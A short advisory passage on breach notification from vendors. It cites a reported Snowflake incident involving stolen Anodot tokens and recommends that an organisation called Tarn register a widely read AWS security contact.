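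A contract can't make a vendor report a breach it hasn't noticed, so the warning may come from someone else. TechRadar's *Snowflake customers suffer data theft attacks after third-party issue* reports that after login tokens were stolen from Anodot, Snowflake itself spotted unusual activity, locked the affected accounts and told their owners. AWS lets each account register a security contact for such warnings, and Tarn should use an address that several people read. A contract may also entitle Tarn to compensation, but that wouldn't undo the theft of a model.
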